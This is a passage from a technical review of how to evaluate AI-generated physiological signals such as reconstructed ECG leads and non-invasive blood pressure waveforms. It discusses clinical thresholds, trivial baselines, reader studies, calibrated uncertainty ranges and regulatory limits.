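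The last step needs enough patients who have the condition. If 1% of the test ECGs show ST elevation, the output of a model that never produces ST elevation will still match the real ECGs on that finding 99% of the time. In the study by Guan and colleagues, physicians found all 26 heart attacks in the rebuilt ECGs, but with so few cases, readers who miss 11% of heart attacks would still find all 26 about one time in 20.

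### The limits and the units they need

The ST limit in the table comes from the Fourth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction, which cardiology societies published jointly in 2018. The voltage limit comes from the Sokolow-Lyon rule for detecting a thickened left ventricle. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine sets the sleep limits in its scoring manual. The American Diabetes Association classes glucose below 70 mg/dL as low. A mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg is the usual first target in septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection.

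| Measurement | Limit | Clinical meaning | Scale needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST level | 0.1 mV rise in two neighbouring leads, higher in V2 and V3 | Possible heart attack | Millivolts |
| S wave in V1 plus R wave in V5 or V6 | 3.5 mV | Possible thickened left ventricle | Millivolts |
| Slow EEG waves | 75 µV from peak to trough, in a fifth of a 30-second window | Deepest stage of sleep | Microvolts |
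| Airflow | 30% fall for 10 seconds | Hypopnoea, with a fall in saturation or an arousal | One constant scale for the night |
| Oxygen saturation | Fall of 3 or 4 percentage points | Confirms a hypopnoea | Percentage points |
| Mean arterial pressure | 65 mmHg | Blood flow to the organs may be too low | mmHg |
| Glucose | 70 mg/dL | Low glucose | mg/dL |

The limit for ST elevation depends on the lead and the patient. In V2 and V3 it is 0.15 mV for women, 0.2 mV for men aged 40 or over and 0.25 mV for younger men. The limit is highest for younger men because healthy young men often have raised ST segments in these leads. An evaluator who applied 0.1 mV to every lead and patient would put many healthy men in the heart-attack category even if the model had made no errors.

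The voltage rule adds two waves together, so errors in the same direction also add up. If a patient's S wave in V1 is 1.2 mV and the R wave in V5 is 2.5 mV, the sum is 3.7 mV, above the limit. A model that makes both waves 10% too small gives a sum of 3.33 mV, which is normal under the rule.

An amplitude error can also cause a proportionally much larger error in a clinical measurement. If a model makes slow EEG waves 20% too small, every wave between 75 and 94 µV falls below the 75 µV limit for counting slow waves. If most of a patient's slow waves are in that range, the report would omit nearly all of the night's deep sleep.

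Errors in overall size matter less for airflow, because the rule compares breathing with the same person's earlier breathing. If a model's airflow is half the right size all night, a 30% fall is still a 30% fall. But this is no longer true if the developer scales each 30-second window separately by dividing it by its standard deviation. Breaths at 60% of their normal size throughout a window also have 60% of the normal standard deviation, so the division makes them look like full breaths and hides the hypopnoea.

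Similarly, when one sensor records saturation for the whole night, a constant error doesn't change the size of a fall. If the sensor reads 2 points low, a fall from 95% to 92% appears as a fall from 93% to 90%, which is still 3 points. This no longer holds when a model fills a gap, because the sensor measures the level before the fall and the model generates the fall itself. If the generated stretch is only 1 point too high, a 3-point fall becomes a 2-point fall and no longer counts as an event.

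### When sensor dropouts inflate the standard deviation

The saturation error of 0.29 standard deviations in the sleep-study model by Pandey and colleagues could be negligible or nearly as large as the 3-point fall of a hypopnoea, depending on how often the finger sensor came loose. Even brief dropouts make a large difference. Suppose that a patient's saturation averages 95% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the sensor reads 0 whenever it comes off. If p is the share of the night that the sensor is off, the variance of the recorded values is:

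(1 − p) × 2² + p × (1 − p) × 95²

The second term grows quickly because a false zero is 95 points from the average.

| Time with the sensor off, in an 8-hour night | Standard deviation | Error of 0.29 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 points | 0.6 points |
| 29 seconds (0.1%) | 3.6 points | 1.0 points |
| 5.3 minutes (1.1%) | 10.1 points | 2.9 points |

Even after conversion to points, the error could come entirely from sensor dropouts. In the last row, the average squared error is about 8.6 points², and a single false zero that the model replaces with 95% adds 9,025 to the sum being averaged. Failing to reproduce about 9% of the false zeros would account for the whole error, even if the model were perfect whenever the sensor was on. An evaluator should therefore remove dropouts before calculating the mean and standard deviation, score only the valid readings, and then count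 the 3-point and 4-point falls in each version of the night.

### A device that always reports the average

Regulators already have accuracy limits for devices that measure blood pressure and oxygen saturation. ISO 81060-2, the international standard for testing automatic blood pressure cuffs, requires an average error within 5 mmHg of zero and a standard deviation of no more than 8 mmHg. The usual test includes at least 85 people with three pairs of readings each, and a second criterion limits how much the average error can vary between people. For pulse oximeters, ISO 80601-2-61 allows a root mean square error of up to 4 percentage points for saturations between 70% and 100%. The US Food and Drug Administration has used a stricter limit of 3 points for fingertip clips.

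Developers often quote "5 ± 8" as a target for models that estimate blood pressure, meaning an average error within 5 mmHg and a standard deviation of the errors within 8 mmHg. If a test doesn't follow the standard's conditions, a model that uses no patient data can meet this target. Suppose the volunteers are young and healthy, with an average systolic pressure of 118 mmHg and a standard deviation of 8 mmHg. A device that displays 118 for everybody has an average error of 0, and its errors have the same standard deviation as the volunteers' pressures, so it passes.

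Such a device would be useless for finding high blood pressure, which worldwide goes undetected in 51% of the men and 41% of the women who have it (Fritzsche and Senner, 2026, *The role of dataset integrity, calibration and signal quality*).

ISO 81060-2 prevents this by prescribing the spread of pressures in the test.

| Share of reference readings | Systolic | Diastolic |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5% | 100 mmHg or lower | 60 mmHg or lower |
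| At least 20% | 140 mmHg or higher | 85 mmHg or higher |
| At least 5% | 160 mmHg or higher | 100 mmHg or higher |

The readings of 160 mmHg or more also count towards the 20% that are 140 or more. The narrowest group that satisfies the systolic rules has 5% of readings at 100, 15% at 140, 5% at 160 and the other 75% at the average, 136. The variance is 0.05 × 36² + 0.15 × 4² + 0.05 × 24² = 96, so the standard deviation is 9.8 mmHg, and the constant device fails even with this group. In a more natural, bell-shaped group with 5% of readings at 100 or below and 5% at 160 or above, the standard deviation is about 18 mmHg, and the device fails by a wide margin.

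In theory, the constant device could pass under the diastolic rules, because the narrowest group they allow has a standard deviation of only 6.4 mmHg. But three quarters of the readings in that group would have to be exactly 83 mmHg, and a bell-shaped group that met the rules would have a standard deviation of about 12 mmHg.

The oximeter limit has the same weakness if its test conditions are left out. Healthy saturation is usually 96 to 99%, so a device that always displays 97.5% will usually be within 1.5 points of a healthy person's true value. Laboratories avoid this problem by having volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen, which lowers their saturation in stages towards 70%. A generated saturation trace tested only on nights when saturation changed little has not been tested over a comparable range.

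Testing a wide range of patients doesn't reveal whether a device is just repeating each person's earlier pressure. Many devices without a cuff need an initial cuff reading for calibration. If a device kept showing that reading, its error would equal the change in pressure since calibration, however much people differed from each other. If those changes averaged zero with a standard deviation of 6 mmHg, the device would meet the 5 ± 8 mmHg limit. This is like filling a gap by carrying the last value forward. The test therefore has to include large changes within each person, and should compare the device with a baseline that repeats the calibration reading. ISO has a separate standard, 81060-3, for devices that measure continuously.

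### How many patients change category

Estimates well within the 5 ± 8 limit can still put many patients on the wrong side of a threshold. For example, if the true mean pressures of 1,000 intensive-care patients follow a bell curve with an average of 75 mmHg and a standard deviation of 10, about 159 of them are below 65 mmHg. The first model in the table below has no average error, and its random errors have a standard deviation of 6 mmHg. The second uses the same information but shrinks each estimate towards 75, which minimises the squared error. The third reports 75 for everyone.

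| | Random errors | Shrunken estimates | Always 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE (mmHg) | 6.0 | 5.1 | 10.0 |
| Low pressures found, out of 159 | 120 | 91 | 0 |
| Low pressures missed | 39 | 68 | 159 |
| False alarms | 76 | 31 | 0 |
| Patients in the wrong category | 115 | 99 | 159 |

The shrunken estimates have the lower RMSE and put fewer patients in the wrong category, but they miss 43% of the low pressures, compared with 25% for the estimates with random errors. Both models could support a better alarm if the hospital set a separate limit for each. The two sets of estimates in this example contain the same information, so raising the limit for the shrunken estimates from 65 to about 67.6 mmHg would give the same 120 hits and 76 false alarms as the model with random errors. A clinician who reads a generated pressure as if it came from a catheter won't make that adjustment.

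The last column shows why studies should report missed cases separately. The device that always reports 75 puts 84% of patients in the correct category.

### The Johns Hopkins pressure waveform

A team at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore tested a system that generates the arterial pressure wave from a chest ECG and a finger sensor (Harris and colleagues, *Non-invasive arterial blood pressure waveform generation in critically ill patients*, *Computers in Biology and Medicine*, August 2026). Clinicians normally measure this wave with a catheter in an artery, which can cause bleeding, clots and infection. Epocrates' *Wearables, AI closely track arterial BP in ICU* (2026) summarizes the main results for clinicians.

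On average, the estimates were 6.42 mmHg away from the catheter readings, with errors of 6.21 mmHg for systolic pressure and 3.41 mmHg for diastolic. The system explained about 73% of the variation in the catheter signal. Part of that variation is the rise and fall within every heartbeat, which a typical pulse timed to each heartbeat would also reproduce, so the 73% doesn't show how well the system follows a gradual fall in a patient's pressure.

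The cuff standard limits the standard deviation of the errors to 8 mmHg, which can be roughly compared with these results. If the errors are bell-shaped with no bias, the average absolute error is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, so the systolic error of 6.21 mmHg corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7.8 mmHg, and the diastolic error of 3.41 mmHg to about 4.3 mmHg. The systolic figure would be just inside the limit, but a few very large errors would push it over, and we can't rule them out from the average absolute error. The smaller diastolic error doesn't necessarily mean better tracking, because diastolic pressures usually vary less than systolic ones and are easier to guess.

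Only 28 of the 66 patients enrolled in the study contributed usable data. Their recordings came to 15,489 five-second segments, about 21.5 hours in total or 46 minutes per patient. Because the segments also had to pass quality filters, Harris and colleagues describe the results as an upper limit on what the system would achieve in practice. Loose sensors and restless patients are common in intensive care, and the excluded recordings may include the moments when a patient's condition was changing.

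A second model that used signals from clinical-grade bedside monitors did only slightly better. According to the summary, this means that the algorithm limits accuracy, not the wearable sensors. But an ECG and a finger pulse may not contain enough information to determine blood pressure, in which case neither better sensors nor a better algorithm would help much. Recording a third kind of signal, or an occasional cuff reading, would be a way to test this.

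The system also gives a confidence range around each estimate. At the threshold, this range could be more useful than the estimate, since a range of 58 to 72 mmHg around an estimate of 65 would prompt a nurse to check with a cuff. An evaluator should test the ranges separately for low pressures. If 5% of readings are dangerously low, the ranges could miss the true pressure for all of them and still contain it for 95% of readings overall.

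As epocrates points out, the study does not show whether the system detects clinically important rises and falls, which matters more than the average error. Knowing how many patients were on each side of 65 mmHg would answer much of that question.

### QT intervals before and after a drug

ECG intervals are easier to check than voltages because rescaling the signal's amplitude does not change them. *ECGrecover* (Lence, Granese and colleagues, 2025), an early study of this kind, measured the QT interval in ECGs that a neural network had completed. This interval matters for drug safety because some medicines lengthen it, which can trigger a dangerous heart rhythm called torsades de pointes.

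Their data were ECGs that a French hospital recorded from 989 healthy volunteers before and after they took 80 mg of sotalol, a heart-rhythm drug that lengthens the QT interval. The network had to complete ECGs in 17 situations. In some it received a short piece of every lead, as on a paper printout, and in others a single complete lead. The team compared it with two GANs and a simple baseline that copies the available signal into the gaps.

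The team used NeuroKit2, an open-source program, to locate the waves in both the real and the completed ECGs. The table shows the average difference in QT and its standard deviation, converted to milliseconds assuming the published values are in seconds.

| Available signal | Lead | Network, before drug | Network, after drug | Copying, before drug | Copying, after drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
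| 0.8 seconds of each lead | II | 10 ± 10 | 10 ± 30 | 40 ± 40 | 60 ± 70 |
| 0.8 seconds of each lead | III | 70 ± 70 | 60 ± 60 | 50 ± 80 | 60 ± 70 |
| 5 seconds of each lead | II | 10 ± 10 | 10 ± 20 | 10 ± 20 | 10 ± 20 |
| 5 seconds of each lead | III | 50 ± 60 | 50 ± 60 | 20 ± 40 | 20 ± 40 |
| Lead I only | II | 10 ± 10 | 10 ± 30 | 10 ± 20 | 10 ± 30 |
| Lead I only | V1 | 30 ± 40 | 30 ± 40 | 90 ± 60 | 120 ± 60 |

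In lead II, the network's QT error is small enough for many purposes. Doctors usually become concerned when the QT interval, corrected for heart rate, exceeds 500 milliseconds or rises by more than 60 milliseconds. The network's error in lead III is 50 to 70 milliseconds, about as large as that rise. Some of this error may come from the measurement, since waves in lead III are often small and their edges hard to find. When 5 seconds of each lead were available, copying the patient's own beats without a model also gave a QT error twice as large in lead III as in lead II.

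Copying is a better baseline than Lence and colleagues suggest. They describe its good results as an artefact, because repeating the same beats preserves the average QT interval. But if a doctor wants the average QT interval of a resting patient, measuring the recorded beats is a good method, and with 5 seconds of each lead available, the network adds little. A network is more useful when the lead was never recorded, as the V1 row shows.

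They also report no significant difference in the network's performance before and after the drug. The average errors look similar, but in several rows the spread is two or three times as wide after the drug. In lead II, with 0.8 seconds available, an average error of 10 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 30 give a root mean square error of roughly 32 milliseconds, compared with about 14 before the drug. A minority of volunteers therefore had much larger errors after taking sotalol, when an accurate QT interval matters most.

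A model can make equal errors before and after the drug and still miss its effect. Suppose a volunteer's real QT interval rises from 380 to 400 milliseconds, and a model gives a typical value of 390 both times. The error is 10 milliseconds each time, but the completed ECGs show no effect from the drug. A better test would calculate each volunteer's change in the real and the completed ECGs and compare the two. The network probably did better than this worst case, because its input included some of each volunteer's own beats.

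The team reduced each 10-second recording to 512 samples, about 20 milliseconds apart, which limits the precision of the measurement. The average error in lead II is half that interval. The paper also describes the measurement inconsistently, once as the time from the Q wave to the peak of the T wave and once as the time to its end. Only the second is the QT interval, and a drug can change the two by different amounts. The reported sizes of the training, validation and test sets add up to 24,031 ECGs, but the original study recorded 15,119, so it is hard to judge how separate the sets were.

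The team scaled the signals to between −1 and 1 before training and compared them on that scale, so they did not test the network's output against voltage limits.

### Intervals and the ST level from a pulse wave

Wang and colleagues used NeuroKit2 to take a longer list of measurements from the ECGs that their model generated from pulse waves. The real and generated ECGs were single-lead (lead II), and the data came from emergency department patients. Their model had the lowest error of five models on all seven measurements, and they conclude that its ECGs better preserve conduction and the ST segment.

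The model had a smaller error than four other models, but that error may still be too large for clinical use. The study also doesn't compare the model with the simplest baseline, a program that reports the same typical interval for everybody. If the real intervals follow a bell curve, that program's average absolute error is about 0.8 times their standard deviation. The last column below therefore shows how large the standard deviation would have to be before the model beat this baseline.

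| Measurement | Average error of the model | Clinical limit | Standard deviation at which a constant guess does equally well |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR interval | 59.9 ms | Over 200 ms: slow conduction from atria to ventricles | 75 ms |
| QRS duration | 38.6 ms | 120 ms or more: conduction block or delay | 48 ms |
| QT interval | 29.3 ms | Depends on heart rate | 37 ms |
| QT corrected for heart rate | 32.2 ms | Over 500 ms: high risk of a dangerous rhythm | 40 ms |

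Normal PR intervals run from 120 to 200 milliseconds, and most QRS complexes last between 70 and 110. Standard deviations of 75 milliseconds for PR and 48 for QRS are therefore unlikely, even among emergency patients, unless the software also made large errors on the real ECGs. The model's PR and QRS measurements are probably less accurate than guessing the typical value every time. The comparison is less clear for the QT interval, because it changes with heart rate, which can be measured from the pulse wave.

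An average error of 38.6 milliseconds could turn a normal QRS duration of 90 milliseconds into 129, which would suggest a block. The PR result is also expected, because each pulse in the source signal begins when the ventricles eject blood, so the signal holds little information about when the atria were activated.

Correcting the QT interval for heart rate adds a second source of error. The study uses Fridericia's formula, which divides the interval by the cube root of the time between beats in seconds. At 75 beats a minute, a QT interval of 370 milliseconds becomes 399. If the generated ECG has the right QT interval but a heart rate of 79, off by the model's typical error of 4 beats a minute, the corrected value is 406. The 7-millisecond difference is modest for one patient, but if the generated heart rates were consistently too high, it would matter in a drug trial designed to detect an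 average effect of 5 to 10 milliseconds.

The study measured the error in the ST level 60 milliseconds after the end of the QRS complex. The average error was 0.14 standard deviations of each 10-second window, against 0.16 to 0.36 for the other models. The error in millivolts therefore depends on the patient's ECG. It is 0.014 mV if the standard deviation is 0.1 mV and 0.056 mV if it is 0.4 mV. Both are below the 0.1 mV limit, but a model that always generated a flat ST segment could also score well.

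Normalisation changes the size of a real ST shift in the same way. An elevation of 0.1 mV is 1 unit in the first patient and 0.25 in the second, so no single limit in normalised units can match the clinical limit for both. The errors in QRS duration also affect the ST measurement, because the software measures the ST level from the point it detects as the end of the QRS complex.

Wang and colleagues had the original recordings, so they could compare the generated and recorded ECGs in millivolts. They could scale each generated ECG by the average standard deviation in the training data, which would also be available for a new patient, and count how many patients cross the 0.1 mV threshold in each direction. Even if the results matched perfectly, the generated ECG would not be enough to diagnose a heart attack from ST elevation, because the definition requires elevation in two neighbouring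 leads and the model generates only one.

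## Testing the signal in its intended use

Doctors and diagnostic programs combine many features of a trace, so a small error in one measurement doesn't always change the diagnosis. A more direct check is to have them do the intended task with the generated signal, then with the real one, and compare the results.

### Three versions of the test

One way to test a generated signal in use is to train a classifier on real recordings and run it on generated ones. This is similar to a hospital running rebuilt ECGs through software it already owns, and Lomoio and colleagues tested their rebuilt leads this way. For invented recordings, the test doesn't measure variety. A model that produced the same textbook example of each disease every time would get a perfect score, although its output would be useless as training data.

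Training a classifier on generated signals and testing it on real ones can expose a generator that produces only one textbook example per disease, because a classifier trained on those examples does badly on real patients. The test therefore suits recordings made as training data. But it can't show that a signal matches the patient it was generated for. If a team shuffled the generated ECGs among patients with the same diagnosis, the classifier would learn just as much from them.

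The slowest version of this test is to have clinicians make diagnoses from both real and generated recordings. They have to read both under the same conditions, because they make mistakes on real recordings too.

Whichever version a team chooses, it should also compare the results with those of a classifier trained directly on the generator's inputs, a comparison that studies often leave out.

### The limit on added information

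A generated channel is computed from the generator's inputs. If x stands for those inputs, g for the generator and c for a classifier, the diagnosis from the generated signal is c(g(x)). This whole chain is itself a rule that turns x into a diagnosis, so the best possible rule for x must be at least as good. In information theory, this is the data processing inequality:

I(D; g(x)) ≤ I(D; x)

Here D is the patient's true diagnosis, and I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Adding randomness to the generator doesn't help, because the random numbers are unrelated to the patient.

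Suppose 1,000 patients have identical lead I recordings, and 100 of them are having a heart attack that raises the ST segment in V3 by 0.2 mV. A model that predicts the average gives every patient a rise of 0.02 mV, which looks normal. A model that draws one of the possible signals at random gives the correct number of patients, about 100, a rise of 0.2 mV, but only about 10 of those patients are having the heart attack.

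A generated signal can still improve results in practice, because the generator has learned from other patients' recordings. *End-to-end non-invasive ECG signal generation from PPG signal* (Yalcin and Latoschik, 2026) describes a network that turns pulse waves into ECGs. It was tested on people playing a virtual reality game, whose movements disturbed the wrist sensor. Heart rates calculated from the pulse wave were wrong by 10.3 beats a minute on average, and those calculated from the generated ECG by 2.8. The pulse wave must still have contained the heart rate, and the network had learned to find it despite the movement. A network trained to estimate heart rate directly from the pulse wave might do just as well, but the study compared the generated ECG only with a standard calculation.

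Giving a network a number that could be calculated from its input can still improve its output. In *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Lead ECG Reconstruction from Lead I*, Nakanishi, Hirata and Kubota (2025) gave their network the number of heartbeats in the recording as an extra input, although the beats can be counted from lead I. The average correlation with the real leads rose from 0.763 to 0.788. They also supplied the heart's electrical axis, which they describe as derived from lead I. The axis is a direction in a plane, so calculating it takes at least two limb leads. If the values came from the full 12-lead ECG, the network received information that a smartwatch recording only lead I doesn't have.

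In a fair comparison, the direct classifier trains on the same patients and diagnoses as the classifier that reads generated signals, and learns its own features. If it does as well, the generator hasn't improved detection. The generator may still be useful, since many programs and most cardiologists expect 12 leads.

### Atrial fibrillation from a pulse wave

Yalcin and Latoschik also tested whether their generated ECGs could reveal atrial fibrillation, in which the atria quiver instead of contracting. It appears on an ECG as irregular heartbeats and missing P waves. They trained classifiers on 19 people, 10 with the condition, and tested them on nine others, five with the condition. The table shows the better classifier's results on 30-second segments.

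| Training ECGs | Test ECGs | Accuracy | Share of atrial fibrillation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 95.1% | 96.7% |
| Real | Generated | 90.6% | 93.3% |
| Half real, half generated | Real | 91.3% | 90.2% |
| Generated | Real | 89.2% | 89.7% |

The generated ECGs clearly retained much of the information the classifier uses. Accuracy fell from 95.1% to 90.6%, but the exact loss is uncertain because the test included only nine people. If each person contributed the same number of segments, one person accounts for about 11 percentage points of accuracy, so the drop is equivalent to misclassifying less than half of one person's segments in addition to the original errors.

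The experiment didn't include a classifier trained on the pulse waves themselves. Pulse waves already show the irregular beats, and smartwatches use them to warn their owners of possible atrial fibrillation. Without that classifier for comparison, we can't tell from the 90.6% whether generating an ECG was worthwhile.

The missing P waves may also mislead a cardiologist. In a real ECG, they are a second sign of atrial fibrillation, separate from the irregular rhythm. A pulse wave contains little direct information about the atria, so a model probably leaves out the P waves because the pulse is irregular. The generated ECG then appears to show two signs when the sensor recorded only one.

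### Why a rhythm test says little about heart attacks

The heart's rhythm appears in every lead, mostly as the timing of the beats. A heart attack usually affects one region of the heart, so the ST segment rises only in the leads that face it, sometimes by as little as 0.1 mV. To show a heart attack, the generator has to get the size of a wave right in a lead that nobody recorded, but Presacan and colleagues found that rebuilt chest leads tend to shrink towards typical values.

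The difference is visible in the results of Guan and colleagues, who rebuilt 12 leads from leads II, V1 and V5 to improve disease detection with wearable devices. Their classifier uses ECGFounder, a network trained on more than 10 million real ECGs. They froze this network and trained only a small final layer, using rebuilt ECGs for the main result. The training and test groups contained different patients. The table gives the AUROC on MIMIC, the hospital collection they also used to train the generator.

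| Condition | Rebuilt from 3 leads | Real 12 leads | 3 recorded leads | 1 recorded lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.975 | 0.977 | 0.972 | 0.970 |
| Slow normal rhythm | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.985 |
| Acute heart attack | 0.843 | 0.873 | 0.679 | 0.687 |
| Heart attack, septal | 0.879 | 0.893 | 0.784 | 0.676 |
| Heart attack, inferior | 0.807 | 0.812 | 0.806 | 0.818 |
| Average of 36 labels | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.784 | 0.755 |

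One lead detects atrial fibrillation almost as well as 12, so any generator that puts the heartbeats in the right places will pass a test on that task. For acute heart attacks, the choice of leads makes a large difference. Rebuilding the missing leads made no difference for inferior heart attacks, which affect the underside of the heart, probably because the input already included lead II, which faces that region.

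The rise from 0.679 to 0.843 for acute heart attacks is weaker evidence for rebuilding the leads than it looks, because both figures come from the same three leads. Rebuilt leads can't add information about the patient that the three don't contain, so a good enough classifier could reach 0.843 without the rebuilt ones. The three-lead classifier was probably far from that good, because the frozen network had learned from 12-lead ECGs and couldn't adapt to fewer.

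Other results also suggest that the classifiers used their inputs poorly. With one lead, the AUROC for left axis deviation (an abnormal tilt of the heart's electrical axis) was 0.283, so reversing the classifier's scores would have given 0.717. For left anterior fascicular block (a block in one branch of the heart's conduction system), the AUROC was 0.960 with three leads and 0.903 with all 12. The 12 leads include those three, so a classifier that used all 12 well would not have done worse.

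The benefit also depended on the hospital. On PTB-XL, the AUROC for acute heart attacks was 0.647 with rebuilt leads and 0.529, close to guessing, with the three recorded leads. For heart attacks at the front of the heart, the rebuilt ECGs did worse than the three leads (0.583 against 0.629). The paper reports a score of 0.873 for real 12-lead ECGs on PTB-XL, but the column containing it is doubtful because 19 of its 24 values match those for MIMIC to four decimal places, which is very unlikely for two different groups of patients.

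### Cardiologists looking for heart attacks

*AI-enhanced reconstruction of the 12-lead electrocardiogram* (Mason, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-designed reader test. The study used 627,842 ECGs from 277,174 patients of one Californian hospital system. The researchers calculated the missing limb leads exactly from leads I and II and used a neural network to estimate the chest leads in millivolts. They scaled every input by the same fixed range, −2.5 to 2.5 mV, which preserved differences in wave size between patients.

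With leads I and II as input, the network explained 54% of the variance in the chest leads. Adding V3 raised this to 73% and reduced the typical error from 0.16 to 0.11 mV, which is still slightly more than the 0.1 mV ST shift considered abnormal.

A separate classifier was then tested on detecting acute heart attacks. Its AUROC was 0.95 on the original ECGs, 0.95 on those rebuilt from leads I, II and V3, and 0.92 on those rebuilt without V3. The classifier takes eight leads as input, and the study did not train one on I, II and V3 alone, so it is unknown whether rebuilding the other leads improved detection. The diagnoses came from computer readings that clinicians had revised, and Mason and colleagues note that confirming a heart attack requires clinical information beyond the ECG.

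The reader test used 238 ECGs. Half showed signs of a heart attack with ST elevation, according to two cardiologists who did not take part in the test. Each ECG came in three versions: the original, one rebuilt from leads I, II and V3, and one rebuilt from leads I and II. The three versions were split at random among three other cardiologists, so each saw every patient once. They didn't know which ECGs were real.

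| Version | Accuracy | Heart attacks found | Missed, out of 119 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.6% | 68.7% | about 37 |
| Rebuilt from I, II and V3 | 81.4% | 62.4% | about 45 |
| Rebuilt from I and II | 75.5% | 51.3% | about 58 |

The cardiologists raised no false alarms with any version. Mason and colleagues concluded that the version with V3 was not inferior to the original, because their test rejected a drop in accuracy of 10 percentage points or more (p = 0.026).

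That margin is generous. Half of the ECGs showed no heart attack and the readers got all of those right, so a 10-point loss in accuracy would mean a 20-point loss in the share of heart attacks found. The cardiologists missed about 21 more heart attacks on the version without V3 than on the originals, yet their accuracy fell by only 9.1 points. On the version with V3, the share of heart attacks they found fell by 6.3 points. With 119 cases, the true loss could be anything from zero to about 18 points, so this version would have failed a 10-point margin on heart attacks found. The study shows that cardiologists can find many heart attacks in rebuilt ECGs, but it can't rule out a clinically serious loss.

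By contrast, the physicians in the test by Guan and colleagues missed no heart attacks but raised many false alarms. Part of the difference may come from how cautious the readers were. Mason and colleagues can separate the effect of caution from that of rebuilding the signals because their cardiologists also read the originals.

### What the clinician should see

The cardiologists who read ECGs for Mason and colleagues didn't know which ones were rebuilt, as a blind test requires. On a ward, that would be dangerous, because an unmarked ST level of 0.12 mV taken from a generated signal looks like a reading from an electrode. A display should mark generated stretches and channels on the trace itself, and the mark should also appear on printouts, in exported files and beside any measurement that software takes from the generated signal.

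The marks should also distinguish calculated leads from estimated ones. A system that records leads I, II and V3 can calculate four more exactly by arithmetic and estimate the other five with a model. The four calculated leads are as reliable as the recorded ones, so marking all nine as "AI-generated" would make the doctor distrust good data.

#### Ranges that reflect the uncertainty

Nakanishi and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout to try to show how far a reader can trust each part of a rebuilt ECG. They repeated each prediction 1,000 times, each time switching off a random 20% of the units in certain layers of the network. They treated the parts of the trace where the predictions differed widely as highly uncertain, and displayed the uncertainty as colours behind the trace.

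The test included 1,588 patients. The correlation between uncertainty and relative error ranged from 0.55 in lead III to 0.81 in V6. The average relative error was 50.8 in the most certain quarter of the data points and 403.0 in the least certain quarter. If these figures are percentages, even the most certain quarter was off by about half the true voltage on average.

The colours can point a reader to the weaker parts of a trace, but they can't show whether the whole trace is reliable. The team divided the uncertainty values in each recording by that recording's maximum, so the highest value is always 1. A very poor reconstruction and an excellent one can therefore get the same colours, much as z-scoring makes a small heartbeat look the same as a large one.

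Dropout also misses the main source of error when the input is a single lead. The two patients described earlier have identical lead I recordings, but their R waves in V3 are 600 and 1,200 µV high. With different units switched off, the network might predict 870 or 930 µV for both, a range that contains neither true value. This variation reflects uncertainty about the average for patients with the same input, not how much those patients differ. Nakanishi and colleagues acknowledge that their uncertainty estimates are not calibrated well enough for clinical use and that the rebuilt ECGs are not accurate enough to detect disease reliably. They suggest trying other methods, such as combining several networks.

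#### Testing whether the ranges contain the truth

A correlation between uncertainty and error doesn't show that a stated range is wide enough. Shrinking every range to a tenth of its width would leave the correlation unchanged, but most ranges would then miss the true value. The direct test is to count how often the stated ranges contain the true value.

The evaluator chooses a clinically important measurement, such as the ST level in V3, and has the model produce a 90% range for it in each new patient. About 90% of these ranges should contain the value measured on the real ECG. With 1,588 patients, chance would move the result by only about 1.5 percentage points either way, so a result of 80% would show that the ranges are too narrow. The evaluator can repeat the count for 50% and 95% ranges. Counting patients is better than counting individual samples, because thousands of easy samples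 between heartbeats would hide failures at the peaks.

The developer can widen ranges that are too narrow by using another group of real recordings. For each patient in that group, the developer divides the size of the error by the model's predicted standard deviation, then finds the number that 90% of these ratios fall below. If that number is 4, the range should be the estimate plus or minus 4 standard deviations. This method, called conformal prediction, works on average for new patients who resemble that group, but it may fail at another hospital.

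A trivial baseline can pass this test too. In the earlier example of a wave with an average height of 1,000 µV and a standard deviation of 400 µV, a range of 342 to 1,658 µV contains the true height for 90% of patients without any model. If the input explains 25% of the variance, an ideal model can reach the same 90% with ranges of ±570 µV instead of ±658 µV, only 13% narrower. A study should report the width of the ranges as well as the share that contain the true value.

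Even ideal ranges miss the true value more often for unusual patients. For patients whose true wave is 1,800 µV high, the ideal model predicts 1,200 µV on average, which is 600 µV too low, and its range of ±570 µV contains the true height only 43% of the time. This happens even though the ranges are correct, because the model can't identify these patients from its input. But they may be the ones with the disease, so the evaluator should report their results separately.

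#### When the system should refuse

The system can also use a range to decide when to give no answer. Suppose the estimated ST level is 0.08 mV and its 90% range runs from 0.02 to 0.14 mV. The range includes both normal and abnormal values, so the display should leave out the estimate and ask for a standard 12-lead ECG. Mason and colleagues let their readers answer "Unable to determine", and a generator needs the same option.

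Refusals need to be tested separately because they can make a system look better than it is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are having a heart attack. The system refuses 200 patients, including 40 of the 50, and finds eight of the remaining ten. Its sensitivity is 80% among the patients it accepted, but it found only 16% of all the heart attacks. The refusals are safe if all 200 patients quickly get a real ECG, but dangerous if they are sent home. A study should report how many patients the system refused and how many of them were ill.

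If the input is insufficient for everyone, the system should exclude that use entirely instead of deciding patient by patient. Regulators have taken this approach.

### What regulators have allowed

On December 8, the FDA (2025) cleared software from the US company HeartBeam that synthesises a 12-lead ECG. The patient holds a small recorder against the chest, and its five electrodes record the heart's activity in three directions for 30 seconds. The software converts this recording into 12 leads with a linear formula fitted to each patient's earlier standard 12-lead ECG. This method is similar to the patient-specific regression that is a strong baseline for neural networks.

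The FDA reviewed the software through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The earlier device was HomeTrak Plus, a recorder that also derived 12 leads from three. According to HeartBeam, the FDA first found the new software not substantially equivalent, but the company won on appeal.

Doctors may use the synthesised ECG only to assess the rhythm by eye, and only in adults.

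| Permitted | Excluded |
|---|---|
| Normal rhythm, including slow, fast and slightly irregular forms | Heart attack and reduced blood flow to the heart |
| Atrial fibrillation | Thickened heart muscle |
| Extra beats from the atria or ventricles | Conduction disorders |
| | Abnormal wave shapes |
| | All other rhythm disorders |

The permitted uses depend mainly on timing, while most of the excluded uses depend on the size or shape of waves. The clearance describes the result as "similar, but not identical" to a standard ECG, and the software must not replace one. The company states that the recorder is not intended for use with automated analysis, which reduces the risk that a program will measure a synthesised ST segment as if it were real.

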